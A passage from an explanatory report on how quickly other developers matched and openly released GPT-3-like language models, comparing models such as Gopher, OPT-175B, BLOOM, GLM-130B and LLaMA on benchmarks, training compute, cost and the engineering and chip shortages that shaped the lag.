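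Megatron-Turing NLG is much better documented. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 270 billion tokens using Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 4,480 A100s. One copy of the model took up 280 GPUs, nearly three times as many as in EleutherAI's whole cluster. Yet Microsoft and Nvidia relied on some of the same public resources as the open groups. They took 11 of their 15 datasets, and about 61% of the training mixture, from EleutherAI's Pile. They also chose the learning rate by extending the trend in OpenAI's published settings to a larger model. The model beat GPT-3 on every test the paper reports for both, though sometimes only slightly. On LAMBADA, for example, it scored 87.2% with examples in the prompt, against 86.4% for GPT-3.

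### Why PanGu-α does not count

PanGu-α came out in April 2021, before any of the models in the table had become public. Huawei and its partners, including Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory, trained this Chinese model on 2,048 of Huawei's own processors. With 207 billion parameters it was larger than GPT-3, but it had probably seen far less text. Cottier read about 40 billion tokens off the published training curve, which gives:

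6 × (207 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP

That is half of Cottier's threshold and about a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

The evidence on how much text PanGu-α was trained on is not entirely consistent. The table of training settings in Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), *PanGu-α*, lists 260,000 steps, which at the batch sizes used comes to about 409 billion tokens. Training on that much text would have taken more compute than GPT-3 used. The team may have planned this longer schedule but not yet completed it. Wu and colleagues' compute figure for PanGu-α also implies about 40 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues still described the training as "on-going" in September 2021.

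Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained" because the prediction error was still falling when they stopped training. The largest model's error was 2.49, slightly below the 2.58 of a version with 13 billion parameters. They ran their standard language tests only on the smaller versions, so the largest model has no scores to compare with GPT-3's. They had not decided whether to release the weights or offer an API.

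### Gopher in seven months

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or 38 days, in November and December 2020. The run must have ended between about 9 and 31 December, six to seven months after GPT-3's publication. DeepMind used 4,096 TPUs in a Google data centre in the US state of Georgia. It had also collected 10.5 terabytes of text and used only about an eighth of it to train the model, whereas Meta had to reuse text to train OPT-175B.

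Gopher was better than GPT-3 overall, but not on every task. Rae and colleagues compared it with the best published results of earlier language models, including GPT-3, and it did better on 100 of 124 tasks. It improved most on reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and less on logic and mathematics. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 57.1% correctly when given examples, compared with 71.2% for GPT-3.

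DeepMind made at least one technical mistake in training Gopher. It stored the model's weights only in bfloat16, which is too coarse to record many small updates. To compensate, it rounded weights up or down at random, with probabilities that preserved small updates on average. Rae and colleagues later found that many weights had still gone many steps without changing, which hurt the model's performance. In tests on a model with 417 million parameters, keeping an extra 32-bit copy of the weights solved the problem. BigScience later kept such a copy when training BLOOM.

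The seven months do not include all of DeepMind's preparation. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models for AI alignment research soon after Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". The project could therefore have been up to 14 months old when the model was ready. Seven months was enough for a rich laboratory already interested in large language models, but one that started only after reading OpenAI's paper would probably have needed longer.

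### Why Google took longer

Google had long experience with language models, and it had the chips to train such a model as early as DeepMind did, since Gopher ran on Google's hardware. By September 2021 it had trained LaMDA-PT, with 137 billion parameters, but Cottier judged this model probably worse than GPT-3. PaLM, which was clearly better than GPT-3, appeared in April 2022. Cottier estimated that Google had reached GPT-3's level about 18 months after GPT-3's publication, 11 months later than DeepMind.

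Cottier attributed the difference mainly to priorities, and thought Google's researchers had found scaling up language models relatively uninteresting. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but added, "it's unclear to me whether it would have been a priority".

Turc's remark is good evidence that Google could have built an equivalent of GPT-3, but much weaker evidence about why it didn't, because Turc was openly unsure about that. Irving had worked on the project at DeepMind and could better describe that laboratory's motives, but could not speak for Google's. Cottier consulted about 17 people with experience developing large language models, but the case about these two laboratories relies heavily on one recollection from each, without any internal plan or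 budget to support it.

Some of the delay may reflect a more ambitious goal, since PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Google was also scaling up a different design. In January 2021 its researchers published Switch Transformer, a model with more than a trillion parameters that used only a small fraction of them for each token. They may have expected this design, which needed less compute per token, to work better than a larger version of GPT-3. The most plausible explanation is still that Google gave GPT-3's particular approach low priority, since it had enough chips and engineers, but the interviews alone cannot establish this.

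### Capability lag and access lag

It took seven months for another developer to train a model at least as good as GPT-3, and 23 months for outsiders to be able to get the weights of one, according to Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities). The first figure, the capability lag, is based on Gopher, and the second, the access lag, is based on OPT-175B.

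For the 16 months in between, OpenAI had competitors with comparable models, but researchers elsewhere could not inspect or alter any of them. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models from other developers before OPT-175B: the seven in the table, LaMDA-PT and DeepMind's Chinchilla. None had widely accessible weights. AI21's API gave customers an alternative supplier from August 2021 but, like OpenAI's, did not give them the weights. Anyone who wanted the weights of a full-size model without applying to Meta had to wait until BLOOM, 25 months after GPT-3.

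The capability lag is harder to observe, because a developer can keep a finished model secret. Before December 2021, someone who relied on public announcements would have thought that nobody had matched GPT-3 for at least a year. Rethink Priorities estimated that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper about nine months earlier, and thought it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepMind also kept the weights private after publication. The model description released with the paper limited its intended users to DeepMind's researchers and added, "We will not make this model available publicly."

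A capability lag calculated from announcements is therefore an upper bound. Another laboratory could have matched GPT-3 before DeepMind did without announcing it. The access lag does not have this problem, because people cannot download a model they do not know exists.

### Who had succeeded by late 2022

Cottier found 13 GPT-3-like models announced up to 1 September 2022, including GPT-3 itself. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known one came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with a university, a state body or both.

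AI21, one of the smaller companies on the list, had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1. The Chinese state supported Baidu through Peng Cheng Laboratory, which supplied computing for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. BLOOM and GLM-130B also fit the description, because Hugging Face worked with French public bodies on BLOOM and Zhipu supplied Tsinghua's GPUs for GLM-130B. Cottier could not find out how much capital Zhipu had, but assumed it was more than $10 million because the start-up could sponsor the whole run. Yandex's YaLM-100B was not on the list but would also have fit, because Yandex was a large company with its own machine-learning research.

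No university, volunteer group or government laboratory is known to have trained a GPT-3-like model without a company as a partner. EleutherAI came closest with GPT-NeoX-20B, but training it depended on GPUs from CoreWeave.

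## Whether the open models were as good as GPT-3

OPT-175B and BLOOM were about as accurate as the original GPT-3 in English, and GLM-130B may have been slightly better. None of them matched the improved models OpenAI was selling by 2022. These comparisons are less precise than they look, because the open groups had to rely on the scores in OpenAI's 2020 paper or on whatever version of GPT-3 the API was running.

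### Meta's tests of OPT-175B

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 language tasks, using OpenAI's prompts and following its procedure as closely as they could. Without examples in the prompt, the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. It did worse on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, every OPT model beat its GPT-3 counterpart, but Zhang and colleagues doubted OpenAI's published GPT-3 scores for that task. On the other three tasks, scores for both OPT and GPT-3 models rose and fell erratically with model size, probably because the tests were small. One has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points.

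Meta left MultiRC and WiC out of its averages because each seemed to favour one family of models. On the remaining 14 tasks, Rethink Priorities put OPT-175B about 2% below GPT-3, which only just met Cottier's 2% limit for a replication. Cottier chose that limit partly because Meta's researchers had called the two models comparable, so it was not independent of the result. With a limit of 1%, OPT-175B would not have counted as a replication.

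It is less clear how OPT-175B compared with GPT-3 when the prompt contained examples. Zhang and colleagues described the average results as similar, but wrote in their chart's caption that OPT lagged behind GPT-3. They also ran GPT-3 on MultiRC through OpenAI's API and could not reproduce the scores in OpenAI's paper, so some of the difference may come from how each company ran the tests.

Meta used the API for its tests of bias and hate speech too, since OpenAI's paper had no scores for them:

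| Test | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, no examples (higher is better) | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| Detecting hate speech, several examples, yes or no (higher is better) | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotyped sentences (lower is better) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet, language ability and lack of bias combined (higher is better) | 60.8 | 60.0 |

OPT-175B was also more likely than GPT-3 to continue a text with toxic language. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training text had made it better at both recognizing and producing such language. They also thought the API might include safety controls that the 2020 model lacked, in which case they were testing a slightly different GPT-3.

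### GLM-130B's lead

Tsinghua KEG reported higher scores than GPT-3's on several tests:

| Test | GPT-3 | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 43.9% | 44.8% |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| BIG-bench-lite, no examples | 4.35 | 13.31 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one example | 11.34 | 14.91 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 13.18 | 15.12 |
| Predicting text from the Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.742 | 0.634 |

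MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from high-school to expert level. A 0.9-point lead means little, because published scores for the same model vary by more than that. OpenCodePapers' *Multi-task Language Understanding on MMLU*, a collection of published results, lists 39.7% for GPT-3 and 39.1% for BLOOM from other teams' papers. With those figures, GLM-130B leads GPT-3 by 5.1 points instead of 0.9, and BLOOM by 5.7 points instead of the 12.7 that the Tsinghua group measured.

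The group's paper has a smaller discrepancy on LAMBADA, the last-word test. Its text gives the lead over GPT-3 as 5.0 points, but the scores in its table differ by 4.0. The larger figure would fit the 75.2% that EleutherAI had reported for GPT-3. The project's description of the model, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, also gives 4.0.

The group found no such advantage over GPT-3 for BLOOM or for OPT-175B, for which it used Meta's published scores. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3 overall, but suspected that the group had highlighted the tests on which the model did well.

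GLM-130B is hard to compare with GPT-3 partly because it reads a passage in both directions, while GPT-3 reads only forwards. When the group tested a version restricted to reading forwards, its accuracy on LAMBADA was only comparable to that of GPT-3 and OPT-175B. GLM-130B's lead on that test therefore seems to come from reading in both directions. Users would still benefit from the lead, but the restricted version is a better guide to whether the group had equalled OpenAI at training a model of GPT-3's kind.

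The other feature is the instruction data in GLM-130B's training text. None of it included worked examples, so it would have helped most when the prompt had none either. On BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, GLM-130B led GPT-3 by 9.0 points without examples but by only 1.9 with three, which fits this explanation. Tsinghua KEG thought both the instruction data and the two-way reading might be responsible, but did not test them separately.

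The instruction data also meant that the group could not fairly test the model on English tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, because the model had trained on similar ones. Meta had compared OPT-175B with GPT-3 on several tasks of this kind, so the two papers cover rather different abilities.

The result on the Pile is the least informative of the six because GLM-130B had trained on other text from that collection, while OpenAI had finished GPT-3 before the Pile existed.

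### Stanford's common test

In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which compared 30 models from 12 organizations on tests that the models' developers had not chosen. Until then, the average model had scores on only 17.9% of HELM's main tests. According to Stanford CRFM's announcement of the study, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), Yandex had published essentially no results for YaLM-100B.

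HELM's 16 main tests, all in English, cover question answering, finding relevant passages, summarizing, judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting texts into categories. HELM measured accuracy and six other properties, including robustness to typing errors and whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. It gave every model the same prompts, normally with five worked examples, and ran each test with three different sets of examples. The work took about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open models and $38,001 of commercial API use.

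To rank the models, Liang and colleagues compared each one with every other on every test:

win rate = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

A model with results on all 16 tests could have up to 29 × 16 = 464 comparisons. A win rate of 50% means that it beat a randomly chosen rival half the time. The models that matter here came out as follows:

| Model | Accuracy relative to the other models |
|---|---|
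| text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3 | First, with a win rate above 90% |
| OPT-175B | Top ten, and the most accurate open model |
| GLM-130B | Top ten, behind OPT-175B |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | Top ten, about level with BLOOM |
| BLOOM | Near the bottom of the top ten |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Outside the top ten |
| YaLM-100B | Win rate below 25% |

OPT-175B did better than GPT-3 in this comparison, although it had done slightly worse in Meta's own tests. For example, it got 29.4% right on a set of artificial reasoning problems in plain English, more than any other text model except text-davinci-002. BLOOM's training text was mostly in languages other than English, so an English-only comparison probably understates its ability. BLOOM ranked higher for robustness and fairness than for accuracy.

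The ranking of the four large models is uncertain, because small changes to a prompt could change a score greatly. On one question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 or 0.636 (out of 1) depending on which five examples the researchers chose. OPT-175B got 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, when it scored each option separately without examples, but only 30.2%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers listed all the options together after five examples. A different prompt format reduced BLOOM's accuracy on another test from about 60% to 8.5%. The researchers could not run some tests on GLM-130B because they were unable to obtain the probabilities it assigned to different answers.

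With this much variation, a difference of two percentage points between OPT-175B and GPT-3 is of very little use to a prospective user. HELM still supports the broader claim that the two models belonged to the same class, and it supports not counting GPT-NeoX-20B as a full equivalent of GPT-3.

The ranking changes if models are judged only on how well they predict text. GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM were consistently among the best at predicting the Pile, tweets and several national varieties of English. Liang and colleagues found that how well a model predicted the Pile was a poor guide to its accuracy on other tasks, at least when comparing models from different developers. Some of the models had also been trained on the Pile, which gave them an advantage in predicting it.

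### The model OpenAI's customers were using

In January 2022, three months before Meta released OPT-175B, OpenAI made better, instruction-tuned models the default in its API. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers can correct this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests and good responses, often using people's judgements of which responses are best.

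OPT-175B was not trained to follow instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave it an instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also repeated itself and could get stuck in a loop. The researchers suggested that instruction tuning might help and thought the model was not ready for commercial use.

The difference was large on some of HELM's more specialized tests:

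| Test | text-davinci-002 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 62.0% | at most 36.2% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 35.0% | at most 16% |
| Artificial reasoning problems in plain English | 65.1% | 29.4% |
| Questions that invite stereotyped answers (BBQ) | 89.5% | 48.4% |

The gap was smaller on most of the 16 main tests, where the best open model was usually within five points of the best model overall. The exceptions were tests that required a lot of factual knowledge or involved finding relevant passages.

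Liang and colleagues attributed much of text-davinci-002's success to instruction tuning. They also cited as evidence an instruction-tuned model from the AI company Anthropic. It had 52 billion parameters and came third for accuracy, just behind a model from Microsoft and Nvidia that was ten times larger but not instruction-tuned. Two models are a small sample, however, and OpenAI had not disclosed text-davinci-002's size or training data, so part of its lead may have had other causes.

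Instruction tuning needs far less computing than training a model from scratch, so open groups could add it later. BigScience instruction-tuned BLOOM to make BLOOMZ, which was much better than BLOOM at new tasks when the prompt included no examples. But anyone who downloaded BLOOM in July 2022 got roughly what OpenAI's customers had been able to use two years earlier.

### LLaMA

As of 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The strongest early candidate for such a model is LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. The largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, almost 20 points more than GPT-3, which is too large a difference for the choice of prompt to explain.

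Meta achieved this by training smaller models on much more text. It used 1 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, over three times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The rule of six gives its training compute:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

This is a quarter of GPT-3's compute and below Cottier's threshold of 10²³ for a GPT-3-like model. Rethink Priorities had estimated, from scaling laws published in March 2022, that developers could match GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. Cottier calculated that this would take a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which is close to what Meta built. The threshold was reasonable for identifying models as good as GPT-3 in 2022, but by 2023 it excluded a model that was better than GPT-3.

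Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and did not allow commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. From then on, people could get the weights without Meta's approval, though they had no licence to use them.

### The lag under each standard

The table counts full months from GPT-3's publication:

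| Standard | First open or gated model to meet it | Access | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least GPT-3's number of parameters | OPT-175B | By application | 23 |
| At least GPT-3's number of parameters | BLOOM | Free download | 25 |
| About GPT-3's training compute or more | OPT-175B | By application | 23 |
| About GPT-3's training compute or more | BLOOM | Free download | 25 |
| Average accuracy within 2% of GPT-3's in the developer's tests | OPT-175B | By application | 23 |
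| Similar accuracy to GPT-3's in HELM | OPT-175B | By application | 23 |
| Similar accuracy to GPT-3's in HELM | BLOOM | Free download | 25 |
| Higher scores than GPT-3's on several of the developer's tests | GLM-130B | By application, at least by October 2022 | 26 |
| Clearly better than GPT-3 | LLaMA | By application | 32 |
| Clearly better than GPT-3 | LLaMA | Leaked copies | 33 |

GPT-NeoX-20B, released 20 months after GPT-3, meets none of these standards. YaLM-100B became free to download after 24 months, but it had fewer parameters than GPT-3 and did badly on HELM.

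Outside researchers could study a model like GPT-3 after 23 months, provided that Meta approved their application. The 25-month lag to BLOOM is more relevant to misuse and commercial competition, because neither Meta nor OpenAI could then decide who had such a model. Parameter count matters mainly to people who study the effects of size, and training compute to those who want to know which groups could manage a run this large. Open or leaked weights took 32 or 33 months, until LLaMA, to make the original GPT-3 obsolete. A business choosing a model in 2022 would have compared the open models with GPT-3's successor, text-davinci-002, so the lag for that comparison has to be counted from text-davinci-002's release.

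## What set the lag: compute, engineering, data and motive

The four open models came out within six months of one another in 2022, but the groups behind them had spent the time since GPT-3's publication in May 2020 very differently. EleutherAI formed within weeks and took a year and a half to produce a trained model. Meta started about 17 months after publication and took less than three months. A shortage of chips held up EleutherAI, BigScience and Tsinghua. Meta could have paid for chips much sooner, so most of its delay must have had another cause.

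### Where the months went

Each project's lag has three parts. The table gives them in months, roughly rounded:

| Model | Before the project began | From start to trained model | From trained model to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| OPT-175B | 17 | 2.5 | 4 | 23 |
| BLOOM | 7 | 18 | 0 (six days) | 25 |
| GLM-130B | 18 | 7 | 1 | 26 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Meta's is around 20 October 2021, based on Cottier's count of 78 days from the start of the project to the trained model, but Meta had formed the team about a month earlier. EleutherAI's is its founding in July 2020, but it didn't begin the GPT-NeoX code until that December. Counting from December would move five months from the second column to the first.

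The final training runs took only about two to four months each, so they explain little of the difference in building time. Three groups wanted to train a large model well before they could. EleutherAI waited more than seven months for GPUs after its code was mostly ready. BigScience prepared for 14 months and got its A100s only near the end. Tsinghua had only borrowed machines for almost five months before Zhipu offered a cluster.

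Meta built its model quickly partly because it started late. By October 2021 EleutherAI had published the Pile, and Nvidia had explained how to train a model on thousands of GPUs. A team that started in June 2020 would have had neither, so Meta could not simply have done the same work 17 months earlier. But DeepMind had finished Gopher by December 2020, which suggests that a rich company with some experience did not need to wait for the Pile or Nvidia's explanation.

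### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

Cottier estimated the costs of GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

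Meta's final training run cost a seventh as much as OpenAI's, by the central estimates. The uncertainty ranges allow anything from about a half to a twentieth, mainly because OpenAI never disclosed how many chips it used or for how long.

Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 teraFLOP/s, while Meta used the A100, which peaks at 312. In 2022 Google charged about the same for an hour of either, so each operation cost about 2.5 times less on an A100. Cottier thought the advantage could be as much as sixfold, because an A100 also has up to 80 gigabytes of memory to the V100's 32, so fewer are needed to hold the model. That is probably an upper limit, because a run this large uses hundreds of chips anyway, and the extra memory mainly reduces the time they spend exchanging data.

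The $1.7 million estimate for OPT-175B's final training run is probably too low. Cottier assumed 33 days of training, but with interruptions the run occupied the cluster for at least 56 days. Meta's engineers put the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. If that was for the whole cluster, 33 days cost about $2.0 million and 56 days about $3.4 million. The estimate for the whole project probably covers the difference, since it is roughly three times the estimate for the final run.

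Salaries and text cost much less than computing. For an average project of this kind, Rethink Priorities put the total cost of computing at 16 times the team's salaries (3 to 81 times). It estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw text cost about $660,000, and that computing cost about 31 times as much. But salaries are a poor measure of how scarce the right people were. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and few people had any such experience in 2020.

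### How skill and money trade off

A skilled team wastes less computing, so it can replicate GPT-3 on a smaller budget. Cottier expressed this in a formula:

budget = K × Q × price × discount ÷ U

| Term | Meaning | Expert team | Weaker team |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Computing for the whole project, divided by computing for the final run | 2 | 5 |
| Q | Training compute of the final run | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
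| Price | Cost of one FLOP on a rented A100 running at peak speed | $2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | $2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Discount | Share of the rental price that the team actually pays | 0.3 (owns its chips) | 0.63 (rents for a year) |
| U | Utilization, the share of peak speed achieved | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Q times the price is about $820,000. That is what the final run would cost at the full rental price if the chips always ran at peak speed. The two budgets are then:

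expert team: 2 × $820,000 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 ≈ $1.0 million

weaker team: 5 × $820,000 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $8.6 million

The weaker team pays almost nine times as much. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that ratio comes from its extra trials and failures, and the rest comes from lower utilization and renting chips. Owning chips depends more on wealth than skill, but Cottier assumed that the best teams tend to work for companies that own them.

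Cottier thought only leading laboratories could match the expert team's figures. Four people with two years' combined experience could match the weaker team's figures, but they would be unlikely to raise $8.6 million outside a company. A start-up with four experienced engineers would fall between the two and might need about $3 million. Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were broadly right, to within a factor of two.

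The open projects give some idea of realistic values for K. EleutherAI's trials and tests took half as long as its final run, so K was about 1.5, not counting the smaller models it had learned from. Meta's own estimate of its emissions implies about 2, as Zhang and colleagues doubled the final run's figure to cover everything else. BigScience's final run produced 37% of its emissions, which suggests about 2.7. With that value, BLOOM's compute of 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP, its average utilization of 32% and no discount, the formula gives:

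2.7 × (3.87 × 10²³) × (2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸) × 1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ $8.5 million

This is not far from the $7 million that *Nature* reported for BLOOM.

On V100s at the same hourly price, the two budgets would have been about $2.5 million and $21 million. OpenAI's rivals could have afforded either in 2020. But for a group that depended on donations, the A100 may have turned an unrealistic request into a realistic one.

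The formula has no term for time, so it leaves out any wait for chips. In 2021, even a team with enough money could not get them at once. Sponsorship let EleutherAI and BigScience train models they could never have paid for, but it also made their schedules depend on their sponsors' delivery dates.

### The code, text and settings

OpenAI withheld its training code and text but published its settings, or hyperparameters. Cottier estimated how each decision affected the projects that followed:

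| OpenAI's decision | Project | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| Withheld training code | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Withheld training text and the code to prepare it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |
| Published hyperparameters (summary) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month saved | 0–3 months |
| Published hyperparameters (detailed post) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks saved | 0–6 weeks |

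The last two rows estimate the same thing. Rethink Priorities' summary of the study gives a month, while Cottier's detailed post on publication decisions gives two weeks, and neither explains the difference. The difference matters little because both intervals start at zero.

Even the first and third rows may overstate the delay for EleutherAI, because the group did most of the extra work they describe while it had no GPUs to train on. If OpenAI had released its code and training text in 2020, EleutherAI would still have had to wait for CoreWeave's GPUs. An earlier start might have prompted CoreWeave to order them sooner, but there is no evidence of that.

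Cottier also estimated the dollar value of the settings. A researcher at an industrial laboratory thought that finding good settings takes about 10% of a project's computing, while Cottier had guessed 35%. Cottier averaged the two figures, giving the researcher's three times the weight, and got 16%, then halved that because other papers had also published usable settings. The result was 8% (1% to 20%), or about $440,000 for a copy of GPT-3.

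Meta's early attempts failed, and the run that succeeded used settings based on OpenAI's, which suggests that the settings were worth more than that for a full-size model. BigScience used OpenAI's learning rate from the start and had far less trouble, though much of the difference was probably due to its number format.

### Megatron-LM

Nvidia did more than OpenAI to make GPT-3 reproducible. In September 2019 it released Megatron-LM, code that uses tensor parallelism to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. In April 2021 its researchers published a paper on combining tensor parallelism with pipeline stages and multiple copies of the model, so that training could use thousands of GPUs.

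EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience and AI21 all built on Megatron-LM. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, the package included an example script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Zhang and colleagues at Meta took their settings for the initial weights from it. They drew the weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.006, which they divided by √(2 × 96), or about 14, for the last step of each part of a layer. The smaller weights there keep the combined contributions of the 96 layers from growing too large. A team without such a script would have had to find values like these by trial and error.

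Nvidia released the code for its 8-billion-parameter language model but kept the weights. It had a commercial reason to share the code, since code for training language models encourages people to buy Nvidia's chips. With a finished model, some of them would not have needed to.

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed saved the teams months of programming, but the teams still had to find and fix the failures that came up during training. Meta used Megatron-LM and still needed experienced engineers on call for two months, and BigScience's first attempt at a model with over 100 billion parameters failed. Sid Black of EleutherAI was glad to have both tools and called Megatron-LM "really fast", but he found them frustrating and slow to work with. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student, thought a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money. Cottier went too far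 in believing that much the same was true of GPT-3 once the 2021 version of Megatron was out.

### Chinchilla and the cheaper route

In March 2022 DeepMind's researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. They trained several hundred models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula for the loss. An online essay, *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, gives its constants:

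loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the error that would remain however large the model and however much text it saw. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. For GPT-3, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00

Most of GPT-3's avoidable error therefore came from too little text. By the rule of six, adding 1% more parameters takes the same extra compute as adding 1% more text. The benefit of each is proportional to its error term times its exponent, which is 0.34 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02 for parameters and 0.28 × 0.25 ≈ 0.07 for text. OpenAI would have gained over three times as much from extra text as from extra parameters.

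The cheapest way to reach a given loss is to make those two products equal. This is how Cottier arrived at an equivalent of GPT-3 with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 ≈ 2.00

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (1.17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a third of GPT-3's compute. But the saving is sensitive to the constants. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, concluded that DeepMind had fitted them badly, and published a new version:

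loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

With these constants, the model that matches GPT-3 with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters and is trained on 780 billion tokens. It needs 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 took only 1.6 times as much. At this scale, the new constants imply about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original constants imply 78.

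Actual models did better than the new constants would suggest. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests with a quarter of the compute. Cottier also pointed to Amazon's AlexaTM 20B, which had roughly the recommended size and amount of training text and beat GPT-3 on some tests. Both models had other advantages over a 2020 model, such as newer designs. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher scores on every task. A threefold saving in compute was realistic by 2023, but the balance between model size and training text probably accounts for only part of it.

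The discovery came too late for the four open projects. EleutherAI and Meta had finished training, BigScience started its run that same month, and Tsinghua had chosen a size that would fit on one server. It would have helped EleutherAI most. By DeepMind's constants, a 15-billion-parameter model would have been equivalent to GPT-3, and training it on EleutherAI's 96 GPUs would have taken about 140 days at the pace of its actual run. Epoch AI's constants imply a larger model, which would have taken about 260 days. A full-size copy would have taken at least 325 days. EleutherAI would have needed considerably more text than the Pile contained, but text was much easier to get than GPUs.

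Cottier did not consider algorithmic insight a significant obstacle, because OpenAI had published the method. That is true of copying GPT-3 exactly, but a group that only wanted a model as good as GPT-3 used up to three times more compute than necessary because nobody yet knew a better method.

### What the same training costs now

In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis re-estimated the cost from tests of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 of Nvidia's newer H100 GPUs. With December 2024 software, training cost 54.2 cents per million tokens, or about $162,000 for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. With January 2024 software, the same training on the same chips would have cost $218,000, so better software alone cut the cost by a quarter in less than a year.

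At their rate of $1.42 per GPU-hour, $162,000 buys about 114,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 128 GPUs, only a third larger than EleutherAI's, could do the whole job in 37 days. Meta's run on 992 A100s would have taken 34 days without interruptions.

The price is about 74 times lower than Cottier's $12 million for the original, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Patel and Nishball used what the chips cost their owner, excluding a rental company's profit. They also extrapolated from short tests in an 8-bit number format and left out failed runs. An inexperienced team renting the GPUs would pay several times more.

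A developer who only wanted to match GPT-3's performance could train a smaller model on more text. If the savings above carry over to the H100, training it would cost about $54,000 to $100,000. The lower figure is close to what the students' copy of GPT-2 cost in 2019.

### Compute or motive

Cottier ranked access to compute as the biggest obstacle and engineering expertise as the second, and did not consider text or algorithmic insight significant obstacles. Publicity about GPT-3 did the most to speed up the spread of such models, followed by sponsorship of computing and then open-source training software. Cottier also argued that the cost of compute had kept anyone from releasing the weights of a GPT-3-like model for about two years.

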